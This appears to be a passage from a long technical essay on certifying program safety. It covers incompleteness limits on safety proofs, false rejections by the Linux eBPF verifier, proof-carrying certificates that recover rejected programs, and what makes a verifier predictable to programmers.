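start:  i := 0, n := 0
1:      wait for a number v
2:      B[i] := v
3:      i := i + 1
4:      if i = 8, set i := 0
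5:      n := n + 1
6:      if n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, set i := 8
7:      go to 1
```

If T is consistent, line 6 never changes i, so the program writes the same numbers to the same cells in the same order as the original, though more slowly. The original has a safety proof in Peano arithmetic, but the longer program has none in T. A contradiction in T would cause a write to B[8] as soon as the next number arrived, so a safety proof would also prove that T is consistent. The old invariant, which keeps i between 0 and 7 at line 1, fails at line 6, and T cannot verify any stronger invariant that would repair it.

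Certification therefore applies to a program's text, not its behaviour. A host that refuses the longer program can still get the same behaviour by running the original. A builder who has only the longer text could make it certifiable by adding a guard that stops the program whenever i exceeds 7.

The construction requires a program that can run indefinitely. If the array program stopped after a thousand passes, line 6 would test only a thousand candidates, and T could check each by calculation. An appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) makes the general point that a consistent theory can prove, for each n, that its first n consequences contain no contradiction, but cannot prove this for all n at once. A program that always stops can still have no fixed limit on the number of candidates it tests if it searches further on larger inputs.

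### Provable equivalence

In the thesis *Provable Conditions in Computational Complexity Theory*, Sachse-Åkerlind (1983) uses searches that grow with the input to study the broader question of how much of what is true about an algorithm is also provable. Sachse-Åkerlind calls two algorithms provably equivalent if a given sound theory proves that they compute the same function. This relation divides the algorithms for a function into provable equivalence classes. The two array programs behave alike but belong to different classes, because a proof that they behave alike would extend the original's safety proof to the longer program. Sachse-Åkerlind proves that every computable function has infinitely many of these classes, each containing infinitely many algorithms.

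What can be proved about a function depends on which class its defining algorithm belongs to. One construction starts with an algorithm A and a time limit r, and produces an algorithm A′ that works as follows on input x:

1. Mark off a strip of memory about log x cells long and write down theorems of T until it is full.
2. If the strip does not contain the theorem "some algorithm computes the same function as A′ and keeps within r on infinitely many inputs", output A(x).
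3. If it does, find which of the algorithms numbered 0 to x finish within the limit on x, and output a number one larger than the largest of their answers.

Suppose T proves the theorem in step 2. Since T is sound, some algorithm k computes the same function as A′ and keeps within the limit on infinitely many inputs. Choose one of these inputs, x, that is larger than k and large enough for the theorem to fit on the strip. On x, A′ outputs a number larger than algorithm k's answer, contradicting the fact that they compute the same function. T therefore has no proof of the theorem, so step 3 never happens and A′ computes the same function as A. This holds even if A itself keeps within the limit, in which case the theorem is true.

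Algorithms like A′ need not be slow. Sachse-Åkerlind finds that with an even shorter strip, the search adds at most x steps on large inputs. Admitting only algorithms that provably halt on every input does not rule out these algorithms, because A′ provably halts if both A and the calculation of the limit provably halt.

Another theorem in the thesis shows that a function computable in linear time can be defined by an algorithm whose provable equivalents all take longer than exponential time on all but finitely many inputs. If a host specifies a task by publishing a reference program and accepts only code provably equivalent to it, an unfortunate choice of reference program would exclude every fast implementation.

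These results concern running time, but a time limit is a safety property, just as a ban on stray writes to memory is. Sachse-Åkerlind cites an earlier theorem by Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft, who constructed a machine that takes n² steps on inputs of length n, although T cannot prove that it takes fewer than 2ⁿ. The machine always stops and is safe under the policy "fewer than 2ⁿ steps on all but short inputs", but T does not certify it.

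### What a better prover can change

The missed programs have no proof in T, so a better prover cannot find one. Among programs that have a proof, a better prover will find more proofs within a given time, and AI systems are becoming much better provers. But Kang and Kim's result implies that even a better prover, if its budget is computable, gives up on infinitely many statements that have proofs.

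Any prover that always stops must give up on infinitely many statements that have proofs. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could put them in a table for the prover to check first. The corrected prover would always stop and correctly decide whether a statement has a proof, which no algorithm can do. The argument assumes only that a machine can carry out the method of proposing proofs, so it applies to AI models as well as blind enumeration.

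The same argument works for certificates alone, because no algorithm decides which programs T certifies. To show this with a variant of Turing's argument, suppose a program C always correctly decides whether T certifies a given program, and let D be a program that runs C on D's own text. If C outputs "certified", D writes to B[8], so T has certified an unsafe program and is inconsistent. If C outputs "not certified", D stops after a finite number of harmless steps, so T can prove D safe by calculating those steps, and C's output was wrong.

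A host whose prover reports "no proof found" therefore cannot tell whether the program is unsafe, has a safety proof that the prover did not find, or is safe but has no proof in T. The host can, however, determine whether a proof within a fixed length exists, say a million symbols, because a machine could in principle try every candidate. Kang and Kim observe that once a computable bound on the search is known, the question becomes decidable and their result no longer applies.

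The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is a recent example. Yedidia and Aaronson also designed a machine that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) mentions a version with 744 states. In October 2026 nobody could prove that this machine runs forever. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis found with Claude. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that volunteers certified it within a day. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof is 17.4 million lines long in the proof language Lean, and six checkers accept it. Together with a proof that the machine halts only if the hypothesis is false, Alpöge's proof shows that the machine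 runs forever.

This machine had always been certifiable in Lean's theory, and a better prover found the missing proof. No prover will find a proof in ZF that the 215-state machine runs forever, unless ZF is inconsistent. In October a host would have had no certificate for either machine, and it could not have learned which one was certifiable from any number of failed searches. Mathematicians know that the 215-state machine has no such proof because they proved it, not because searches failed.

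### Real machines are finite

Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, which real machines lack. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* lists four desirable properties of a verification method: it is sound, needs no human help, proves every true result, and always finishes. No method has all four unless memory is finite. On a real computer, the contradiction search eventually runs out of room for n. By then it has tested finitely many candidates, and T can prove that none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1.

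However, the proof that finite memory guarantees is the state-by-state check that Kang and Kim dismiss as impractical. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) shows that even a weak arithmetic has a finite proof for each bounded stretch of a contradiction search, but does not claim a limit on proof length that holds for all stretches. A much shorter proof may exist in a particular case, but knowing that memory is finite gives no way to find it.

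Watching a program run is no substitute for a proof, even when the program is very short. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes a six-state machine that eventually halts if it has enough tape. The number of steps it takes is larger than a tower of powers of ten whose height is itself given by such a tower.

The short proofs that engineers use also tend not to depend on the size of memory. The invariant for the array program would be the same on a machine with a thousand times as much memory. A proof of this kind establishes safety for memories of every size, which is the stronger claim that T may be unable to prove.

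### Builders choose what they write

A more practical objection is that builders do not pick programs at random. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) notes that people usually analyse programs in specific contexts, where the general limits may not cause trouble. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* focuses on particular classes of programs and properties to try to raise few or no false alarms. Kang and Kim similarly argue that engineers should design a system so that its safety can be proved before deployment, rather than build it first and look for a proof later.

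Evidence from very small programs partly supports the objection. To find the longest run of any five-state machine that halts, researchers had to analyse 181,385,789 machines, and they settled every case needed for the answer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* gives that answer as 47,176,870 steps. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the proof uses no technique beyond ZF, so the smallest machchine size at which ZF fails to settle halting is somewhere between 6 and 215 states. Every missed program described above was also deliberately designed to have no proof.

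But hard cases also arise in programs that nobody designed to be hard. One six-state machine, Antihydra, poses a problem resembling the Collatz conjecture, which asks whether repeatedly halving even numbers and enlarging odd ones by a simple rule always leads to 1. According to BusyBeaverWiki, nobody can determine the longest run of a six-state machine that halts without solving such a problem. Antihydra may still have a proof, as the Riemann machine did, so it is a hard case but not a known example of a safe program that ZF cannot certify. Sachse-Åkerlind calls it "only a hope" that natural algorithms avoid the anomalies in the thesis.

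The hope seems reasonable for programs like a packet filter or the array program, because the builder knows why the program is safe and can usually turn that reason into an invariant. The hope is weaker for a program that runs other people's code, since its safety may depend on programs the builder never chose. Builders also have to recognise that a program is certifiable before they put effort into writing it. No algorithm can do this for every program, so they have to rely on familiar patterns, such as loops whose invariants they already know.

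## How an automatic verifier rejects safe code, and how a supplied proof can recover it

An automatic verifier can also reject a safe program that has a short safety proof, because with limited time it searches only for simple kinds of proof. The Linux kernel's verifier does this often enough that several research groups have looked for ways to get the rejected programs accepted. One remedy brings back proof-carrying code, but only where the kernel's own analysis fails.

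These programs are written for eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into a running kernel to handle network traffic, enforce security rules or monitor performance. The name stands for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", but *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers chose it only because it was familiar, and that the older packet filter did not influence the design. A compiler turns the user's program, usually written in C, into instructions for an imaginary machine with eleven 64-bit registers. If the verifier accepts these instructions, the kernel translates them into native machine code and attaches the result to a hook, so that it runs every time a particular event occurs, such as the arrival of a packet.

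The verifier must prove that the program stays within its memory, uses each value according to its type and stops on every input. Necula and Lee's host received a safety proof along with the code, but the Linux kernel receives only the code and must find a proof itself while loading the program.

### Running a program on ranges

The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes the five records the verifier keeps for each register. Four are ranges, with a signed and an unsigned range for the whole register and another pair for its lower 32 bits. The fifth is a tristate number, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. For instance, the tristate number 01x0 stands for binary 0100 and 0110, or 4 and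 6.

Each instruction has a rule for updating these records. If r1 is in the range [2, 6], adding 10 puts it in [12, 16]. When nothing overflows, the rules for adding and subtracting two ranges are

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

A rule is sound if the new set contains every value that the instruction can produce from values in the old sets. The new set may also contain values that never occur, and these cause false rejections.

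At a conditional branch, the verifier follows both outcomes unless its records show that only one is possible. It also narrows the records on each path, so r1's range of [5, 15] becomes [11, 15] on the path where r1 is greater than 10. The program passes if every check on every explored path succeeds for all the values in the records.

The verifier is in effect searching for an invariant made up of separate facts about single registers. The invariant for the array program has this form, because it only restricts i. (eBPF would refuse the array program anyway, since it never stops.)

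Following paths separately makes the verifier's records more precise, but twenty independent branches in a row give about a million paths. The verifier skips a path if an earlier visit to the same instruction covered its current state, and it rejects the program after processing a million instructions. An instruction that lies on a thousand explored paths counts a thousand times toward this limit, so a fairly short program can exceed it. The limit still applied in May 2026, when the kernel developer eddyz87 (2026) proposed better error messages in *bpf* for programs that reach it.

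### A buffer of 800 bytes

*Keel* works through a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program saves two stack traces, which are lists of the functions active at a given moment, one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. Simplified, it reads:

```
1   usize := get_stack(buffer, 800)
2   if usize < 0, stop
3   ksize := get_stack(buffer + usize, 800 - usize)
```

The kernel function get_stack writes a trace to the address in its first argument, using at most the number of bytes in its second. It returns the number of bytes written, or a negative number if it fails. So after line 2, usize is between 0 and 800. The second trace starts at byte usize and takes up at most 800 − usize bytes, so it ends no later than byte 800, the end of the buffer.

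The verifier computes the same end from separate ranges:

- start: [0, 800]
- length: [800, 800] − [0, 800] = [0, 800]
- end: [0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]

An end at byte 1600 would require usize to be 800 for the start and 0 for the length. No run can produce that combination, but the two ranges don't record that both quantities depend on the same number, so the verifier rejects the program.

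Sun (2025), in *Re*, a message to the eBPF developers' mailing list, describes other programs that the verifier rejects because it loses track of a relation between values. One copies the lower 32 bits of r8 into r1 and continues only if r1 is at most 499. Later it uses the lowest nine bits of r8 as a position in a 501-byte table. Nine bits can hold numbers up to 511, but the earlier test keeps the position at or below 499. The verifier applies that test to the range of r1 and leaves r8 unrestricted, so it rejects the program for a possible write at position 511.

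Another program sets r3 to 0 if a certain byte differs from 6. Later it reads from an address based on r3, but only if the byte equals 6. A range cannot leave out a single value in the middle, so the verifier's range for the byte is still 0 to 255 after the first test. The verifier therefore follows an impossible path, on which the byte first differs from 6 and later equals 6, and finds an invalid read there.

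### Dead paths

No run can take that last path, so it is a dead path. Vishwanathan and colleagues study dead paths that the verifier could rule out from its existing records. Suppose the range for r1 is [0, 15] and its tristate number is 1111, so r1 must be 15. At the test "r1 ≤ 10", an older version of the verifier checked only the range and followed both outcomes. On the path where the test succeeds, it shrank the range to [0, 10]. It then reconciled the range with the tristate number by raising the lower bound to 15, which gave the impossible range [15, 10].

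The verifier could not represent an empty set, so it did not recognize from this result that the path was dead. Instead, it reset the range to all possible values and continued. With so little information left, it might well find an apparent violation in code that never runs. Even if it found none, it had used part of its million-instruction limit on a dead path. Vishwanathan and colleagues trace such contradictions through more than three years of bug reports. In one case, the networking system Cilium could not load its valid programs after a machine restarted, and a whole cluster lost its connections.

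Kernel developers had patched individual cases. A general check is harder because a range can overlap the span between a tristate number's smallest and largest values without containing any of its values. The tristate number x100 stands for 4 and 12, both outside the range [5, 11]. Vishwanathan and colleagues solve this with a function that takes a tristate number and a value z, and returns the smallest member greater than z. To compare x100 with [5, 11], the check first tests whether 5 is a member. It isn't, so the check finds the next member, 12. Since 12 is past the end of the range, the two sets have no value in common.

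The full check covers all five records in constant time and drops a path as soon as they contradict one another, and only then. It made verification 1.48 percent slower on average. The function for tristate numbers is now part of Linux. But the check cannot detect a dead path if the verifier's records do not contradict one another. In the program that tests a byte for 6, the value 6 fits all five records of the byte on the dead path, so the verifier would still follow it.

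### Keeping relations in the kernel

The 800-byte program would pass if the verifier kept relations between quantities. A set of records that can do this is called a relational domain. Standard ones include zones, which bound the difference of two quantities, as in x − y ≤ c; octagons, which also bound sums; and polyhedra, which allow any linear inequality. Octagons are enough here because the fact needed, start + length ≤ 800, bounds a sum.

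Octagons take more computation than separate ranges because the number of possible bounds grows with the square of the number of quantities, and a new bound on one pair may tighten the bounds on others. *Keel* describes relational domains as impractical inside the kernel because of their running time and the amount of code they add, all of which the kernel would have to trust.

A verifier using octagons would also reject Sun's two programs. "The byte differs from 6" is not a linear inequality, and the argument about position 499 depends on how the program selects bits. Sun mentions that the verifier could handle the byte test by splitting its state to record that the values differ, but every such test would then add states to explore.

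An analyser outside the kernel can do more computation than one inside it. Prevail, which runs as an ordinary user program, tracks relations between registers. If the kernel relied on Prevail's verdict, it would have to trust all of Prevail's code, but a supplied proof removes this need.

### Proof on demand

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) applies this idea to single checks. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed it to the kernel's developers as a set of changes to the existing verifier. The verifier analyses a program as before until a check fails. Let P be the condition under which the program takes the current path, and C the condition that the check requires. The kernel then forms the statement

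φ = P ∧ ¬C, "the program takes this path and the check fails".

If no input makes φ true, C holds whenever the program takes the path, and the rejection was false. BCF settles the matter as follows:

1. The kernel traces back from the failed check to the instructions that affect it.
2. It goes through these instructions again, this time writing each result as an exact formula in the unknown inputs, with no ranges. The branch conditions along the way become part of P.
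3. It pauses the analysis and sends φ to a program outside the kernel.
4. That program runs the SMT solver cvc5, an automatic prover for such formulas, which looks for a proof that φ is impossible.
5. The kernel checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the kernel narrows its records, or drops the path if the proof shows it to be dead, and continues.

Sun compares a solver of more than 500,000 lines with a proof checker of about 5,000. Of the two, the kernel has to trust only the checker. The kernel also writes φ itself, just as Necula and Lee's host computed the verification condition. BCF keeps their division of labour but requires much less proof, because a certificate no longer has to cover the whole program and most checks need none.

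Gödel's theorem does not limit these proofs, because φ concerns a finite number of bits. Sun points out that two of the checker's 50 rules, bit-blasting and resolution, would in theory be enough to refute every impossible φ. Bit-blasting replaces arithmetic with logical operations on single bits, and resolution combines the resulting clauses. The other rules keep proofs short. Sun still limits a proof to 8 megabytes in *[PATCH RFC 02/17] bpf* (2025).

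Proof-Carrying BPF (2026), a related system, searches for proofs earlier, when the program is compiled. According to *Keel*, the Proof-Carrying BPF compiler runs a copy of the kernel's verifier, finds the checks that would fail, obtains a proof for each and stores the proofs in the program file. A user who loads the program therefore does not need a solver. This works only if the copy correctly predicts where the real verifier will fail, because the file contains no proof for a check that the copy passed.

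### The 33-step proof

For the 800-byte program, let s stand for usize and o for the start of the second trace as the machine computes it. The second trace then ends at t = o + (800 − s). The kernel's statement φ is "0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and t > 800".

On paper o is simply s. The machine gets there by widening s from 32 to 64 bits, adding it to the buffer's offset of 0 and keeping the lower 32 bits of the result. The proof has to justify each conversion. Its 33 steps, numbered from 0, establish the following:

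| Steps | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 < 800 is false |
| 1 | s + (800 + (−s)) = 800 |
| 2 | 800 − s = 800 + (−s) |
| 3–22 | o = s |
| 23–24 | t = s + (800 + (−s)), so t = 800 |
| 25–29 | t > 800 is false |
| 30–31 | if φ is true, then t > 800 |
| 32 | contradiction, so φ is impossible |

Each step comes with the rule and the earlier steps that justify it. Step 24, for example, names the rule "if a = b and b = c, then a = c" and cites steps 23 and 1. (BCF's own checker accepts one of steps 3 to 22 without checking it, one of 13 bugs that *Keel* reports.)

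Twenty of the 33 steps deal with the conversions, and steps 1, 2, 23 and 24 recover the relation that the verifier had lost. The proof never uses the range of s, which is 0 to 800, because in 32-bit arithmetic the sum is 800 whatever s is. The verifier still needs that range for other checks, such as whether the length is non-negative.

The whole proof is 852 bytes. Other proofs are much longer, even for facts that a person would find just as easy. In Sun's example, a program takes a random 32-bit number and shifts it right by 31 places, copying the sign bit into the empty places, which leaves either 0 or −1. It then applies a bitwise "and" with −134, which leaves either 0 or −134. If the result is negative, the program compares it with −136, and if they are equal, it reads a register that holds no value yet.

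The two are never equal, but the tristate number treats each unknown bit as independent of the others, and −136 fits both the pattern and all four ranges. The check for contradictory records therefore cannot remove this path either. The solver's proof that the path is dead is 715 steps and 17,244 bytes long.

### How many programs the proofs recover

With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 (79 percent) of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. *Keel* tested a larger version of the same collection, and 1,226 of 1,588 program files (77 percent) loaded. The verdict on each file was the same with BCF's checker as with Keel's. According to *Keel*, BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF have together made thousands of rejected programs acceptable.

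The collection contains many near-duplicates. Starovoitov (2025), one of eBPF's maintainers, replied to the proposal in *Re* that many of the failures looked alike, and asked which gaps in the verifier they revealed beyond the three in Sun's research paper. Sun (2025) answered the next day, also in *Re*, that many of the 1,588 files came from the same source code, compiled with different settings. The 512 files were those left after Sun removed the ones for which the verifier had processed the same number of instructions and states.

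Sun later agreed that many failures had similar causes and attributed this to how they were collected. Recompiling a program with other settings is a good way to find false rejections, because the source code stays the same and only the compiler's choices differ. But the same weakness in the verifier can then be counted many times. So although BCF can repair 79 percent of the failures in this collection, that figure is a poor estimate of how many rejected programs it would rescue for developers in general.

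The kernel can check most proofs quickly. In *Keel*'s measurements, 98.6 percent of the certificates took about 12 or 13 microseconds to check. The others had a median size of 5.4 kilobytes, and BCF's checker took a median of 110 microseconds to check them. Sun's proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds. That proof was close to the checker's 8-megabyte limit, if the limit is in binary units. These times exclude the solver, which the user waits for while the program loads in BCF and during compilation in Proof-Carrying BPF.

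### Programs that stay rejected

With BCF, the verifier still rejected 109 of the 512 programs and 362 of the 1,588 files. Neither Sun's proposal nor *Keel* sorts these rejections by cause, but the design suggests some likely causes. Under the proposed changes, the verifier requests two kinds of proof, one that a memory access is in bounds and one that a path is dead. Sun's rough list of error messages from the original rejections also includes other errors, such as ones about the contents of a register when the program exits. Neither kind of proof would resolve such an error on a path that runs can take.

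Programs that exceed the million-instruction limit are also difficult to recover with a proof, because the kernel requests one only when a particular check fails, and in these programs every check may succeed until the verifier reaches the limit. A proof that a path is dead lets the verifier stop exploring that path, but it cannot help with a program that has too many live paths. Loops often create these live paths, because the verifier may go through the same loop many times with slightly different records.

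Sun suggests another use of the checker that would address this. For each stretch of code without branches, the user would supply the set of states the program can be in when it reaches that stretch. The kernel would go through the stretch once for each supplied state and check that the resulting state belongs to the set supplied for the next stretch. It would request a proof only where it could not confirm this itself.

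Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, describes a prototype that goes further and bases the whole analysis on supplied invariants. A certificate might contain a loop invariant that relates the loop's counter to a position in a packet and to the packet's end. The kernel's checker tests this invariant against much the same requirements that Necula set in 1997, but an automatic tool outside the kernel now looks for the invariant. The prototype handles only a subset of eBPF programs. In early experiments, it did particularly well on larger programs, where the existing verifier has many paths to explore.

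Other designs require more work from the programmer. *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues) has programmers annotate their C code with the facts a proof needs, and its compiler carries the annotations through to a small checker for the compiled program. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza, Zavalía and colleagues, 2025) uses types to express these facts. Its tool, VeRefine, infers the types automatically, and programmers can read them to find out why verification failed. VeRefine outperformed Prevail on most of the industrial programs tested.

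An earlier project, ExoBPF, supplied general proofs for whole programs. *Keel* reports that the proofs became very large and that the project ended. Fink's checker accepts only a fixed set of reasoning steps specific to eBPF, and limits both the structure of a certificate and the work of checking it.

A certificate for a whole program also needs a written safety policy. BCF could avoid writing one because the existing verifier still determines what to check. Fink considers the need for a policy a central problem of the design. The policy must cover every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource it may hold, and it must change whenever the kernel's developers change any of these.

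## What programmers must be able to predict about a verifier

BCF's proofs get a program accepted only after the kernel has refused it. By then, developers have designed, written and compiled the program. They need to know which designs the verifier will accept while they are still choosing between them.

Soundness does not make a verifier predictable. A sound verifier would remain sound if it tossed a coin before each analysis and rejected the program on tails, but programmers could not predict whether it would accept their code. If the verifier were also complete, they would only have to write safe code, but no sound verifier for a general programming language is complete. Programmers therefore have to know which safe programs the verifier accepts, as well as which programs are safe.

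If a verifier always stops, a programmer can find out whether it accepts a finished program by running the verifier on it. For eBPF, the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* describes trying to load the program as the only way to find out. At the design stage, however, the programmer has no finished program and wants to know whether any program that does the job can pass. One rejection doesn't settle this, because another program with the same behaviour may be accepted.

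### Predictability and its parts

A verifier is predictable to the extent that a competent programmer can tell, from its published rules and a program's design, whether the program will pass. Predictability involves several requirements that a verifier can meet or fail separately. In the table, V(P) is the verdict on program P.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Published rules | A document states which programs pass, in terms of the language that programmers write |
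| Repeatability | V(P) depends only on P and on known settings, so a second run gives the same verdict |
| Stability | V(P) = V(P′) if P′ differs from P only in ways that do not alter its meaning, such as the names of variables |
| Compatibility | If one version of the verifier accepts P, so do all later versions |
| Modularity | If each part passes when checked against the interfaces of the others, the whole program passes |
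| Known limits | The programmer can estimate how much of each limited resource the check will use |
| Informative rejection | A rejection names the fact that the verifier could not establish, and where the program needed it |

Necula and Lee's packet filters did well on the first requirement. Programmers wrote the filters in machine instructions, and the safety policy described those same instructions, so they could see from the precondition which loads had a proof. Most eBPF developers write C or Rust, while the verifier examines compiled instructions. The verifier also has no formal specification, as Lim and Han (2024) point out in *SafeBPF*, so its code is the only complete statement of its rules. That code grew from 5,245 lines in March 2019 to 15,274 in May 2024.

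Whether a verifier gives the same verdict every time depends partly on how it limits its own work. The eBPF verifier's limit is a count of instructions, so a busy machine may take longer but will reach the same verdict. A time limit would make the verdict depend on what else the machine was doing. Small variations in output matter less if the verdict stays the same. According to the Rust Blog's *Enabling the parallel frontend on nightly* (2026), a recent experimental version of the Rust compiler that checks code on several processor cores may print error messages in a different order from one run to the next.

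If a verifier is unstable, programmers must predict how its verdict will respond to changes that should not affect it. Recompiling the same source code with different settings is one such change, and it produced many of the false rejections in Sun's test collection for BCF. With verifiers that rely on SMT solvers, renaming a variable can make a proof fail.

The Linux kernel documentation promises that future kernels will accept every program that earlier ones accepted. Older kernels may still reject new programs, so a developer who ships one program to many customers has to satisfy the oldest verifier that any of them runs.

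A verifier can keep such a promise without exceptions only if it was sound from the start. If an old version accepted an unsafe program by mistake, a sound new version has to reject it. Rust has faced this problem too. In *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment* (October 2026), jsnell reported a program that gets around a data type's requirement on how long its contents must remain valid. A corrected compiler would have to reject that program, and might also reject harmless ones that use the same construction.

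Modularity lets a programmer change one part of a program without worrying about the rest. The eBPF verifier often lacks it, because it follows paths through the whole program. Suppose a stretch of code has ten independent branches, with about five instructions between each branch and the next. If the verifier cannot skip any path, it processes about 10,000 instructions, a hundredth of its limit. Two such stretches in a row have twenty branches, and the total rises to about 10 million, ten times the limit, so the verifier rejects the combined code even though it would accept either stretch alone.

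Rust's compiler checks each function against the declared types of the functions it calls, without examining their bodies. A programmer can therefore rewrite a function's body without causing a rejection elsewhere, as long as its declared type stays the same. Tratt (2026) suggests in *Local Reasoning for Global Properties* that such language designs may become more useful now that AI writes so much code. In Tratt's experience, AI often produces good individual functions but struggles with code that requires understanding the whole program.

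Programmers can't always predict whether a program will exceed a published limit. Besides the million-instruction limit, the Linux kernel documentation lists limits on consecutive branches, nested function calls, the number of states the verifier keeps for each instruction, and the number of maps (shared data structures) a program uses. A programmer can count maps in the source code, but can't tell from it how many states the verifier will keep for each instruction, because that depends on which paths the verifier skips.

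### The language-verifier gap

In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) describe a mismatch between the rules of the programmer's language and those of the verifier, which they call the language-verifier gap. A programmer writing in C follows the rules of C, and so does the compiler, but the eBPF verifier also checks the compiled code against requirements that are not part of C.

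To study its effects, they searched the change histories of three well-known projects: Cilium, the load balancer Katran, and Aya, a library for writing eBPF programs in Rust. They found 72 commits (recorded changes to the code) that dealt with verifier rejections, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. They sorted the developers' workarounds into five groups.

| Workaround | Cases |
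|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeded a limit | 27 |
| Rewriting source code so that the compiler produces different instructions | 22 |
| Rewriting code so that the verifier keeps track of a value | 15 |
| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Reimplementing a standard function | 1 |

The counts add up to 74, apparently because the table includes two problems the study discusses from the research systems BMC and Electrode. Jia and colleagues describe the largest group as 27 of 72, but BMC's problem belongs in that group, so it probably contains 26 or fewer commits.

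BMC speeds up Memcached, a program that keeps frequently requested data in memory, by answering some requests inside the kernel. The design calls for two eBPF programs, one for incoming packets and one for outgoing packets, but the developers had to split the code into seven programs to stay within the verifier's limits. Each program jumps to the next, and they have to pass information to one another through maps, which slows them down.

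Even after the split, the programs that loop over a packet's contents were too complex for the verifier, although they checked the packet's bounds correctly. BMC's developers therefore had to reduce the maximum size of the data it handles. Unlike the split, this changed the program's behaviour, because larger requests that the original design could have answered safely in the kernel now have to take the slow route. The kernel's developers have since raised the verifier's limit, which helps later programs but came too late for BMC's design.

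The compiler caused the 22 cases in the second group. In one, a Cilium function fetched a packet's start address from a field that the kernel's interface declares as a 32-bit number. The compiled code loaded the address into one register and then copied it to another with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier treated the first register as holding a packet address, but after the copy it treated the second as holding an ordinary number. It therefore rejected the program when the program used the second register as an address to read from. The developers fixed this by writing the load in assembly language inside the C function, since the compiler does not optimise such code.

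They could not have predicted the error from the C source. The error message referred to a register that the C program never mentions, and another version of the compiler might have chosen different instructions. Jia and colleagues add that many eBPF programs pass only at one of the compiler's optimisation settings, because the verifier relies on patterns that the other settings do not produce. Ordinarily a C programmer can turn optimisation off without affecting whether the program is correct.

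In the third group, developers rearranged code that was already clear. One Cilium program used a jump so that two pointers could share the lines that check a network policy. In the combined code, the verifier's records no longer showed that the shared variable held a pointer. The developers moved the lines into a function that the compiler copies into both places. Programmers usually try to avoid such duplication in compiled code.

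One of the nine verifier bugs shows why the promise of compatibility is only a partial remedy. The verifier mishandled certain constant offsets from a pointer and rejected a correct Cilium program. The kernel's developers had already fixed the bug, but some kernels that Cilium supports did not have the fix, so Cilium's developers changed their program to avoid such offsets.

These commits show that false rejections affect experienced developers and have several causes, but not how often they happen. The researchers found the commits by keyword and did not compare them with the number of programs that passed without trouble. Developers may also have fixed many rejections before committing anything, and abandoned designs leave no commit.

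Jia and colleagues also proposed Rex, a system in which developers write kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust. The compiler and some run-time checks replace the separate verifier, so a program that compiles does not have to satisfy a second set of static rules.

### Rejections that do not name the missing fact

A developer who can't predict a rejection can still learn from it if the error message is good enough. For *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 936 reports of rejections from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests. They rebuilt the programs with one compiler and one kernel version, and the verifier still rejected 235.

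In 191 of the 235 cases, the developer's fix changed the program's source, and the study classifies these as program bugs. In the other 44, the source was correct, and the remedy was in the compiler for 18, in the environment (such as the kernel's configuration) for 14, and in the verifier for 12. In one of the compiler cases, the verifier rejected a program that read a field and added 1 to it when it was compiled with optimisation turned off. The remedy was to change a compiler setting.

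Most rejections in this sample were therefore correct, or at least appeared to be. But the study classifies cases by where the fix was made, so it may count a change to a safe program as a bug fix when the developer was only trying to satisfy the verifier. Many of the workarounds that Jia and colleagues found were source changes of this kind. Zheng and colleagues also started from reports of all kinds of rejection, while Jia and colleagues started from changes made by experienced teams and kept only false rejections. Neither study measures what share of rejections are false in everyday work.

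The error messages did little to distinguish these cases. For 47 percent of the rejections, the kernel returned EINVAL, a general error code for an invalid argument. The accompanying text was only slightly more specific. After Zheng and colleagues replaced register names and offsets with placeholders, 82 different messages remained, and 15 of them had more than one cause. The most common, which reports an invalid memory access through a "scalar" (an ordinary number), appeared in 28 cases with nine different causes.

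This message can appear whether or not the source code has a bug. One program that triggered it converted an offset within a packet directly into an address without adding the packet's starting point, so its developer has to fix the code. Another set a pointer to the place after either an IPv4 or an IPv6 header, checked the pointer against the end of the packet, and then read the data it pointed to. That source code is correct, but the compiler merged the two cases in a way that hid the pointer from the verifier, so the developer has to find a way around the compiler.

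The message reports where the verification stopped, but a developer needs to know where the verifier's records stopped showing the fact it required. The verifier's full log contains this information because it can list the records for every register after each instruction. Zheng and colleagues wrote a tool, bpfix, that searches the log for it. For the second program, bpfix finds a point where the records show a packet pointer in register 5 and a later point where they show the number 40. It then prints a message that names the required fact, marks the relevant source lines and suggests a type of repair.

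A test of whether bpfix's messages help used 75 repair tasks for language models. In each task, the model received a faulty program with either the verifier's raw log or the message from bpfix, and had one attempt to fix it. A fix counted only if the program loaded, worked correctly and still did what the source was meant to do.

| Model | Size in parameters | Repairs with the raw log | Repairs with bpfix |
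|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 22 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| GLM 5.2 (hosted) | not listed | 28 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
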